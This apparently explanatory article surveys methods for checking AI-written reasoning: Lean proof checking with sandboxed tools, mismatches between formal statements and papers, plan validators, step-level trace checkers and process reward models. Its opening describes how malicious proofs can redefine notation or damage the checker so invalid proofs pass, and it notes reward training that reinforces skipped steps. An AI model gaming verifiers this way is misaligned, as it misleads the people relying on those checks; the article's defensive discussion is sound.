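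If the author is honest, the check marks and the list of axioms are usually enough. The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks for proofs that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it builds, and these could redefine the notation so that a theorem doesn't mean what it appears to mean, or damage the system that checks it.

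### Checking a proof against a fixed statement

The strongest protection currently available is a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party submits a solution file that contains the same theorem with a proof. The settings for the earlier example would look like this, in the format that *Comparator*'s README describes:

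```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["and_swap"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"]
}
```

Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no harm. It then exports the proof terms and checks them outside the sandbox. To pass, a solution must use only permitted axioms, and its statement must match the challenge exactly, including every definition the statement depends on. A solver who redefines "and" to make the theorem easier will therefore fail.

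In its strictest mode, comparator checks the proof with several kernels written by different people in different languages, so an invalid proof would have to pass all of them. This guards against bugs in Lean's own kernel, which are rare. Xena links to an August 2026 postmortem of a bug that made the kernel unsound.

Rute (2025) had written on the Lean community's chat forum that a tool of this kind may wrongly reject a few good proofs but must never accept a bad one. According to Comparator's README, nobody had independently tested how well the tool withstands malicious input. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems already uses Comparator to verify every submitted solution.

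Faster tools provide less of this protection. Axiom's *verify proof* also compares a proof with a fixed statement, but it assumes that the Lean environment behaves correctly. Its documentation says that a sufficiently creative adversary could make an invalid proof look valid, and that Axiom doesn't expect to fix this. The tool suits someone checking thousands of their own model's attempts, but a prize competition should use comparator.

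### Whether the statement means what it should

Even comparator does not check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem. Xena gives an example of a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement in Anthropic's proof avoids this problem by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0.

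A mistake that makes a formal statement false does little harm, since nobody can prove the statement, but a mistake that makes it easier to prove is worse. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. An author who forgets this can write a statement that Lean proves at once but that differs from the one in the paper.

An expert can spot such errors in a two-line statement, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in October 2026. Xena estimates that about 5,600 lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. These include definitions of most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. AI wrote this library, and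 Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups.

Xena describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This argument works if a definition describes the wrong group, because the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition is too broad, the theorem could still be proved, because it states only that every simple group is on the list. Someone still has to read the definitions to rule out this error.

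OpenAI's releases show how much a Lean proof and its paper can differ. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results in October 2026, in a release of 722 papers. Xena reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code.

Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, somewhat fewer than 45% of the papers. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who knew only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could wrongly assume that the proof covers the conjecture.

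In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere in topology but not in smooth structure. A single such space disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the Lean theorem does not cover.

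The prose proof and the Lean proof can also differ when their conclusions agree. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding any Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem from translating a whole text so that each definition and argument keeps its meaning. A model that succeeds at the first task may have changed or replaced the written argument. They report that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem that Lean checked still holds, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

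Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it doesn't establish how often a good translator would be wrong about ordinary papers.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem differs from its sources in milder ways. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used one AI agent to compare selected results with the published papers and another to challenge the first agent's findings. The Lean proof follows the broad classical strategy, but some intermediate results cover only the special case the proof needs, and others use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical errors in either version. Anyone reusing one of these intermediate results would need to know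 about the differences.

The meaning of a theorem can also change after someone has checked it. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) describes connecting two large Lean libraries and warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has reviewed. If a later update changes a definition, the library may still build without errors even though its theorems mean something else. Guu concludes that people must rely on the judgment of maintainers and experts, as mathematicians always have. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn, for similar reasons, that rushing it would probably do lasting damage.

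### Errors in published proofs

Formalization can also reveal mistakes in the human literature. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, rewrote it in 24 days as about 43.1 million lines of Lean. For comparison, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which people wrote by hand, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

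Most of the problems that Axiom found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Another 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list of simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the 1986 proof depended.

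The theorem is true, as is the classification. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes reaching it by an alternative route. The original proof had a correct conclusion but a faulty step, like the model-written olympiad solutions in which graders found such errors, and the mistake stood in the literature for 40 years. Formalizing the proof made the error hard to overlook because the kernel would not accept a false assertion as a step.

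### Translating ordinary solutions step by step

Few models solve everyday problems in Lean, but another program can translate their prose into Lean afterwards. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this one step at a time. A language model first splits the solution into steps. If its output is unreadable, a simple program splits the solution at full stops and line breaks instead, which can break a number at its decimal point.

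OpenAI's GPT-4o then decides whether each step needs checking. If it does, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem whose assumptions are the facts the step uses and whose conclusion is the step's claim. The Lean REPL checks whether the theorem is well formed. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model that writes Lean proofs, tries up to 16 times to prove it, and Lean checks each attempt. Every step gets one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved.

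One example concerns a shirt on sale for $14.40, which is 60% off the original price. The model's step concludes that the shirt originally cost $36. With shorter names, the translation is:

```
theorem shirt (sale original : ℝ)
    (h₁ : sale = 14.40)
    (h₂ : sale = 0.4 * original) :
    original = 36
```

Lean proves this, but the important step is recognizing that "60% off" means paying 40%. The translator put that step into assumption h₂, which Lean accepts without checking. If the original model had interpreted the phrase as paying 60%, it would have answered $24. A translator that made the same mistake would have written 0.6, and Lean would have proved that answer too.

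The method can check more than arithmetic. In another example, a step claims that an expression is zero if and only if x + 4 = 0. Lean proves both directions of this claim for every real number, while a calculator could test it only at a few values.

Liu and colleagues ran the method on solutions to 500 competition-style problems by Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements. They report this as 72.2%, but their counts give 70.6%. The prover proved 25,017 of the statements (81.2%), or about 57% of all steps. Geometry had the lowest success rate, with 72.3% of statements proved.

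Proved steps were only moderately more likely than steps the prover failed on to come from solutions with a correct final answer (56.7% versus 40.4%). This is an indirect measure of whether a step is correct, because a solution with one bad step may contain ten good ones. Liu and colleagues don't compare the labels with human judgments of each step, so we don't know what share of the bad steps the method caught.

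Mistranslation is one reason the link is weak. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated 18.6% of the Lean statements as poor matches for the original steps. Proving a poorly matched statement gives no support to the step. A failed proof is also hard to interpret, because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. The four labels do not include "disproved", which would at least separate false statements from hard ones.

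Because the labels are so noisy, Liu and colleagues don't reject a solution when a proof fails. They train a small neural network to turn the sequence of labels into a score, and combine this with the score from a process reward model, which estimates how likely each step is to lead to a correct answer. They tested whether the combined score could pick the right answer from five attempts by Llama 3.1 on a set of 500 problems called MATH-500:

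| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 49.1% |
| Majority vote | 50.5% |
| Lean labels alone | 55.1% |
| Best process reward model alone | 58.1% |
| Two ordinary reward models combined | 59.6% |
| Lean labels and process reward model combined | 60.0% |

The Lean labels clearly carry some information, but on this test they added only 0.4 points more than a second ordinary reward model would have. With DeepSeek-Math instead, the advantage was 2.3 points. The researchers estimate that checking a step takes about four to eight times as many model queries as scoring it with a process reward model.

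Proving each step of a solution separately doesn't prove the answer. Each Lean theorem may assume results from earlier steps, but it records no dependency on the theorems for those steps. In the pencil problem with the faulty 38, the multiplication would therefore fail but the subtraction could still pass.

Translation has improved greatly since Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used GPT-4o and a prover with 7 billion parameters. Hales reports that in May 2026 a group at Meta translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Current models would probably translate and prove more of the steps in an ordinary solution. They would still have to choose the assumptions for each step, and Lean would still accept 0.6 as a translation of "60% off".

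## Symbolic states recorded after each step

A goal state in Lean lists what is left to prove. Other formats record what is currently true, either as the values of some variables or as facts about a small world such as a grid or a delivery network. If a trace gives the state before a step, the action and the state after it, a program that encodes the rules can apply the action to the first state and compare the result with the recorded one.

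### Checking a plan

Researchers in automated planning have worked this way for more than twenty years. A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Its problems usually come in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, as two files. The domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and the task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a truck in Paris with a package for London. In simplified notation, the drive looks like this:

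```
drive(truck, Paris, London)
  preconditions   at(truck, Paris), connected(Paris, London)
  delete          at(truck, Paris)
  add             at(truck, London)

State before      at(truck, Paris),  in(package, truck), connected(Paris, London)
State after       at(truck, London), in(package, truck), connected(Paris, London)
```

The preconditions must hold before the action. To get the next state, a checker removes the facts under "delete" and inserts the facts under "add". All other facts stay the same, so the package is still in the truck.

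The standard plan checker is VAL. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) calls a plan executable if every action's preconditions hold when that action is taken, and valid if the goal also holds in the final state. An executable plan produces exactly one sequence of states, so VAL can rebuild the states from the actions without searching, and the planner doesn't have to record them. This made it practical to check the roughly 5,000 plans in the 2002 planning competition, a number that *PDDL2.1* (2011) says required automated checking.

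A shared checker also helps people agree on what the language means. Howey and colleagues observe that few people read a formal definition in full, and that a proof that a planner is correct depends on how the people who wrote the proof understood the definition. Developers can test their understanding by running plans through VAL.

When a precondition fails, VAL suggests changes to the state that would satisfy it. King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* gives the example of Bob, who may read a book if he has it open or if it isn't worth reading. Bob has a closed book that is worth reading, so VAL suggests either opening it or making it not worth reading. Either change would satisfy the precondition, but only opening the book is a sensible repair, and neither suggestion identifies where in the plan Bob should have opened it.

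Language models can now write long plans that pass this check. Corrêa and colleagues gave several models 360 new tasks and ran every plan through VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, since superseded, solved 245, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. One valid plan from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini's total fell to 231. Renaming doesn't affect VAL or a conventional planner, since neither uses the meaning of a name.

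A model can also write out the states itself. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce a chain of triples, each with a state, an action and the next state, and used VAL to check every transition. This exposes errors in tracking the state that a list of actions would hide, and gives more detailed feedback for training. A small Llama 3 model produced valid plans for 94 of 100 block-stacking tasks when the feedback identified the failed precondition or wrong effect, compared with 89 when the feedback was only "valid" or "invalid". On a version of the tasks with obscured names, the figures were 64 and 49.

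A correct chain of states shows only that the plan is valid, not how the model produced it, although Verma and colleagues describe the VAL checks as protection against unfaithful reasoning.

### A robot, three moves and a forbidden cell

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) on a grid and has to reach (2, 1) without entering (1, 1). Moving east adds 1 to the first coordinate, and moving north adds 1 to the second. Here are three possible traces, with the position recorded after each move:

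```
          Trace A            Trace B            Trace C
step 1    east  → (1, 0)     east → (1, 0)      east  → (1, 0)
step 2    east  → (2, 0)     east → (2, 0)      north → (1, 1)
step 3    north → (2, 1)     east → (2, 1)      east  → (2, 1)
```

All three traces end with the robot recorded at the target, so a checker that looked only at the last recorded position would accept them all. Trace A is valid. In trace B, the checker recomputes the third move and gets (3, 0), which doesn't match the record. In trace C, every update is correct, but the robot passes through the forbidden cell. To catch this, the checker needs an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. Here the invariant is that the position is not (1, 1), and it fails after step 2.

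Neither test can replace the other. Recomputation doesn't check whether the trace enters a cell it should avoid, and an invariant check is only as reliable as the recorded position. If trace C had recorded (2, 0) after its second move, it would have passed the invariant check but failed recomputation.

Invariants are harder to check when something changes continuously between two recorded states. PDDL allows actions that last for a period and have conditions that must hold throughout, such as a battery staying above its minimum charge. Howey and colleagues give the example t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. Checking only the two ends would miss the violation, so VAL has to find where such expressions cross zero. If a condition is too complex to verify, VAL has an option to assume that it holds, and the verdict then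 depends on that assumption.

### Turning an ordinary question into states and rules

The robot's checker must have the rules of movement and the forbidden cell before it can start. PDDL provides these in the domain and task files, but a question in ordinary English has no such files. VeryTrace, described in a July 2026 workshop paper by Zhong and colleagues, uses language models to produce something similar.

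One model reads the question and extracts a context with four parts. For the robot, they could be:

- **Initial facts**, which describe the start and may stop being true: the robot is at (0, 0).
- **Assumptions**, which hold throughout: moving north adds 1 to the second coordinate.
- **Invariant constraints**, which every state must satisfy: `position != [1, 1]`.
- **Goal constraints**, which only the final state must satisfy: `position == [2, 1]`.

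A second call to the model translates the prose reasoning into steps of four types. An ASSUME step brings in a premise from the context. A COMPUTE step contains an expression that a program can run and the change it should produce. A DEDUCE step draws an inference using one of a few named patterns, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". One of these patterns, "direct", is a catch-all for inferences that fit none of the others. A CONCLUDE step gives the final answer. The second move of trace C could become the following step, with some fields left out:

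```
{
  "inference_type": "compute",
  "claim": "The robot is at (1, 1)",
  "premises": ["step_1"],
  "compute_expr": "position = [position[0], position[1] + 1]",
  "updates": {"position": [1, 1]}
}
```

The trace must then pass four checks. The structural check confirms that each step has the fields its type requires and cites only earlier steps or facts. The constraint check tests the invariants in every state and the goal constraints in the last one. The step check reruns the expressions in COMPUTE steps, and a language model judges whether each DEDUCE or ASSUME step is acceptable. Finally, a language model judges whether the conclusion follows from the earlier claims, assuming they are correct. The step above would pass the structural check and the step check but fail the constraint check.

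If a trace fails, the original model gets a report of which step failed and why, and revises its reasoning. This can happen up to five times.

VeryTrace leaves deductions in natural language, so they need a judge. *LogicTrack* (2026) instead translates each deduction into solver input before the model writes the next step. Only conclusions that the solver has verified can serve as premises later. VeryTrace lists such solvers among its future plans.

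### Why the context comes first

VeryTrace separates the two stages because a translator that has read the reasoning may make it look consistent. With trace C, it could leave out the forbidden cell, and the trace would then pass. The model that extracts the context never sees the reasoning, so it can't adjust the context to fit.

The separation gives less protection against additions. The published instructions tell the translator to combine the extracted context with any further assumptions or constraints in the reasoning. A mistaken assumption could therefore enter the context, and a later check would compare the reasoning with a context that already contains the mistake. The check could miss a misreading of "60% off" in the shirt problem for this reason.

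*VeryTrace* compares the two-stage method with a version that translates everything at once. On competition mathematics, the two-stage method scored 90.00% and the single-stage version 86.67%, a difference of one problem in 30. The two-stage method also did better on small grid-planning tasks, with 94.67% against 88.44%. It did slightly worse on family-relationship problems, which have few explicit constraints to extract, with 69.33% against 70.67%.

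### What the VeryTrace scores measure

The main tests covered three kinds of task: 30 problems from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition; 300 trials in which a robot had to cross a grid with obstacles; and CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a short story are related. The baselines were the model without any checking, Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to test its own answer, and Natural Program, in which it writes deductive steps and checks them against their premises. These are the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba:

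| Method | AIME 2025 | Grid planning | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 83.33% | 60.33% | 36.00% |
| Natural Program | 83.33% | 68.33% | 58.33% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.67% | 70.00% | 70.33% |
| VeryTrace | 90.00% | 89.33% | 70.00% |

VeryTrace got 27 AIME problems correct, compared with 25 without checking and 26 with Chain-of-Verification. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. The planning gain is far more convincing, with 268 successes in 300 trials compared with 210 for the best baseline. A simulator ran the proposed moves to decide whether each plan succeeded, so this score didn't depend on VeryTrace's own checks.

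On CLUTRR, the gain over Chain-of-Verification disappears. The paper lists 1,048 test questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,048 gives a score of 70.00%. All the CLUTRR scores in the main results fit a 300-question test, in which case the two methods differ by one question.

Weaker models improved too. Llama 3.3 went from 3.33% to 26.67% on AIME and from 8.67% to 36.33% on planning. However, the stronger Qwen model translated and audited Llama's work in these runs, so part of the improvement may have come from Qwen. The results in the table avoid this problem because the same Qwen model did everything.

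All these scores count correct answers after up to five rounds of repair, not how often the checker was right. An answer can count as correct even if the checker rejected a sound trace before the model's next attempt, or accepted bad reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. A small separate test on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with known errors, measured the checker directly. On grade-school mathematics, the checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. That is accurate enough to be useful for triggering repairs, but far less reliable than a mechanical proof checker. The test is also weak evidence of how the checker would perform on harder mathematics, where translation is more difficult.

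Another experiment replaced the recomputation and executable constraints with judgments by a language model. The AIME score fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, the same as with no checking. On planning, the judges did slightly better than the full system in small grids (99% against 98%) but worse in medium (84% against 91%) and large grids (77% against 82%). They still kept most of the gain over no checking, so much of the benefit in planning seems to come from laying out the steps and sending back specific complaints, whether code or a language model produces them.

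Programs also did less of the checking than the four-part description suggests. On AIME, they handled 80.7% of the checks on COMPUTE steps but only 10.8% of the checks on constraints, and a language model handled the rest. In the planning tests, programs handled 62% to 71% of the COMPUTE checks and 36% to 43% of the constraint checks. On CLUTRR, they handled only 2.8% and 0.8%, so VeryTrace relied almost entirely on language-model judges there.

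### Asking for the state while the model is working

VeryTrace runs only after the answer is complete, whereas *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks the state while the model is still reasoning. At regular intervals, the system copies the running model and prompts the copy for particular values, such as the moves made so far in a maze. Ordinary code then tests those values. It can return true, false or unknown, because an unfinished trace may not contain enough information for a verdict.

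The original model keeps writing during the test. If the code finds a violation, the system discards everything after the point where it made the copy, adds an explanation of the error, and lets the model continue from there. After five failed corrections, the system reports that it has no solution. A trace with no violations takes no longer than it would without checking, except that the system must wait before any action that writes data.

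Any answer the system returns has passed every test, but the tests use only the values that the copy reported. Bhat and colleagues note this exception to their guarantee. If the copy reports a move that the model didn't make, the code will run correctly but check the wrong state. The system can avoid this risk for tool calls by reading the function name and arguments directly from the call.

### Following a search that branches

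Recomputation works best when each step moves the state forward, but this is rare in long chains of thought. A model may guess that a puzzle's blue house is third, reason from that guess, reject it, try the fourth house and then return to an earlier idea. A single list of states cannot show which guesses are still open.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, represent such a trace as a tree. A language model, the parser, first assigns each step one of seven operations and writes its content in a fixed vocabulary, so that two wordings of the same fact become identical. A program called the engine then applies the operation:

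| Operation | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|
| DERIVE | Adds a result below the state it depends on |
| ASSUME | Opens a branch for a hypothesis |
| VERIFY | Records the outcome of a check |
| PRUNE | Closes a branch |
| CONFIRM | Commits to an answer |
| RESTATE | Notes that an existing result has come up again |
| META | None, because the step has no content ("let me see") |

Fixed rules, which define eleven kinds of failure, then compare each step with the tree as it stood before that step. Only the parser uses a language model, so the same parse always produces the same tree and the same failures.

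One trace comes from the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 3, the model tried (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) at step 50, got 30 and rejected it. At step 53 it tried (2 × 3) × (2 + 3). The text is different, but the engine matches it to the state it closed at step 50 and records a repetition. If the model had needed 30 for a new purpose, the engine would have treated the same calculation as legitimate reuse.

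To find wrongly abandoned branches, a program has to check whether each one could still have led to a solution, which a record of the trace alone doesn't show. ARBOR uses the known answer for logic puzzles, tries the remaining arithmetic in the 24 Game, and runs a planner from the current state in planning problems. It counts leaving a branch as a failure if a solution was still reachable, and as justified otherwise.

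Such failures can waste a lot of text without making any step invalid. When the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 abandoned a workable hypothesis and later returned to it, the detour typically took up about 21% of the trace's text. Those traces were hardly more likely than others of the same length to end in a wrong answer, so scoring only the final answer would not have revealed the problem.

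### How well ARBOR finds failures

Four language-model researchers reviewed steps that ARBOR had flagged, along with steps flagged by simpler methods. The table shows how often they agreed that the step was a failure of the stated kind, with the best of the simpler methods for comparison:

| Kind of failure | ARBOR | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 64% | 62% (similar wording nearby) |
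| Abandoning a workable branch or subgoal | 32% | 27% (words such as "alternatively") |
| Searching on after a correct answer | 77% | 11% (redundant text after the answer) |
| Unsupported deduction | 78% | 11% (low model confidence) |

ARBOR has a clear advantage on the last two. On repetition, it does about as well as a text comparison, though it found only 37% of the repetitions the reviewers confirmed, compared with 45% for text similarity. One reason is that the reviewers often counted a restated result as repetition, while ARBOR records it separately. The reviewers rejected about two thirds of ARBOR's flags for abandoned branches. It is hard to tell from the text whether a branch could still have worked, but the high rejection rate means there is only weak support for one of the framework's main purposes.

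The failure counts also helped predict which traces ended in wrong answers. Li and colleagues scored these predictions after adjusting for length, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Across the three tasks, ARBOR scored 0.95, compared with 0.91 for five simpler signals combined. On logic puzzles alone, ARBOR scored 0.67 and the simpler signals scored 0.75.

The method depends on the parser, which was at least 89% accurate on every task. That figure does not count confusions as errors if they make no difference to the tree or if the parser had too little context to resolve them. On steps with content to extract, the parser extracted it exactly right between 78% and 85% of the time. The researchers developed the parser on the same 120 traces they used to measure its accuracy, and a review on fresh traces was still in progress. They warn that the parser would need retuning for other model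 families. They also exclude mathematical proofs and most work by agents, where a program cannot easily decide whether a branch is still workable.

### Traces that look like programs

A checker can also use a trace whose states nobody can recompute. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small model to write its reasoning as a series of Python-like function calls. Each step has a name from a short list for the task, and the trace records its inputs and outputs. Python can't run the functions, because no code implements a step such as "find the patient's age in this note".

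The main test used medical scores. The model reads a patient's notes and adds up points according to a set of rules. A simplified trace could look like this:

```
analyze_input(note)                →  rules: [age over 65, diabetes, recent surgery]
get_data(note, "age")              →  71
evaluate_rule("age over 65", 71)   →  1
get_data(note, "diabetes")         →  yes
evaluate_rule("diabetes", yes)     →  1
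accumulate_score([1, 1])           →  2
```

The first step lists three rules, but the trace evaluates only two. A program can detect this by counting the `evaluate_rule` steps, without any medical knowledge. If the patient has had no recent surgery, the missing rule adds nothing and the answer of 2 is still correct. Training that rewards correct answers would then reinforce skipping the rule.

Leng and colleagues call such tests audits and wrote them by hand. On the rule-based scores, 14.0% of traces failed the audit of how many rules were evaluated. Of these, 21% had a correct answer, compared with 47% of the traces that passed. The points were added up incorrectly in more traces (20.3%). Of those, 26% had a correct answer, compared with 48% of the rest.

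A different task, in which the model applied a formula, showed no such link between passing the audit and answering correctly. An arithmetic audit failed 49.0% of the traces, but 84% of the failed traces had a correct answer, compared with 83% of those that passed. The audit required exact equality, while the benchmark accepted any answer within a set tolerance, so many of the failures were probably harmless rounding. Other audits check only a trace's structure. If the model copied 71 from the wrong line of the notes, every count and sum in the example would still pass.

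The format had little effect on the model's overall accuracy. The model using it averaged 59.9% across ten benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for a model that had the same kind of training but wrote ordinary prose. The model using the format scored higher on the medical benchmarks and lower on some science questions.

Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that nobody has to write by hand. A statistical model learns which sequences of step names are common for a task and flags the unusual ones. On the rule-based scores, the most typical third of the small model's traces were 57% correct, and the least typical third were 32% correct. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, the more typical traces on the same task were wrong slightly more often. A sequence can be common because the model repeats the same mistake.

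## Steps that only a judge can check

A program can count the rules in a medical trace, but deciding whether a rule applies to a particular patient takes medical knowledge. Checking a step that cites a theorem or generalizes from a few cases also takes subject knowledge, unless the step is written in a formal language. People can label such steps, or developers can train a model on those labels to score new steps. A general-purpose model can also read the trace and give a verdict, as in VeryTrace's audits of deductions.

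### What a step label means

The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. People read model-written solutions to competition problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). A positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral covers unclear cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Supervision stops at the first negative step in each solution.

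OpenAI used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Three steps at 0.9 each give a score of about 0.73. When the model chose the best of many attempts at each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. It clearly beat majority voting and a scorer trained only on final answers.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the ability to find errors. Each of its 3,400 solutions has one label, which gives the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then wrongly equates cos θ with cos(180° − θ), which has the opposite sign, and gets cos(−28°). The next step correctly replaces this with cos 28°, since an angle and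 its negative have the same cosine.

It is debatable whether a step counts as correct when it follows from a false line. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling only the earliest error. Even so, experts with doctoral-level training and access to reference solutions often disagreed. The team required three matching labels from at most five experts and discarded about 30% of the solutions. Their benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

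Later benchmarks use other conventions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often trivial. Benchmarks also differ on steps that are true but poorly justified. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while some other sets always count it. A judge trained under one convention can therefore lose points under another even if it makes no mathematical mistake.

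### Where trained scorers stand

Human labels are expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. One method, Math-Shepherd, restarts a model from a step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that this measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. Scorers trained on such substitutes tend to be poor at locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on pseudo-labels and the best score for one trained with large-scale step annotation.

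A ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on faulty solutions and b on sound ones, which is 2ab/(a + b). A judge that accepts every solution therefore scores 0, even if most of the solutions are sound.

Good scores on ProcessBench have not carried over to harder material. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 answers by leading models of 2025 to recent olympiad-level problems, and people spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained scorer that gets 78.3 on ProcessBench, got 37.3 on the same task with these answers, below the 50 that guessing would give. The weaker general models failed by accepting almost every step. One solution stated a general claim but proved it only for a single input, and an open model from ByteDance accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

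Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to make labels for proofs written in prose. A Claude model writes each proof as a series of sentences, pairing each sentence with a Lean step, and never sees Lean's output. If Lean rejects a step, that sentence and all later ones get the label "incorrect". A second model discards failures that come only from the Lean code. The researchers trained a small model on the result and compared it with an identical model trained on PRM800K and with larger general models:

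| Judge | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | Olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

The last two columns give the plain average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing scores 50. Unreadable output counts as wrong, so a model can score below 50. Training on Lean's labels helped with full proofs, while training on PRM800K helped with the short solutions in ProcessBench, which resemble the PRM800K data. The general models, which had no special training, scored much higher on proofs.

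These labels are less mechanical than they sound, because a model decides whether each failure was mathematical. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 rejected steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound. All four general models that the researchers tested disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of 200 proofs in a test set made the same way. The models may share a blind spot, or some of those labels may be wrong.

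*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) improved a trained scorer by giving it more context. Most scorers receive only the problem and the steps so far, but this one also receives its own verdicts on the earlier steps and the text of the later ones. Including the later steps reduced how often it placed the first error at the wrong step from 37.6% of cases to 15.7%. Without them, it often misplaced the error because a detour looked like a mistake until the model came back to it. Because the scorer needs the later steps, a solution must be finished before any of its steps can be judged.

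The largest version scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best earlier scorer in the comparison (74.3). OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model from 2024, had scored 87.9. Outside mathematics, the new scorer found the earliest error in 54% of agent trajectories, compared with 45% for the best method built on GPT-4.1.

### Judges that are too lenient or too strict

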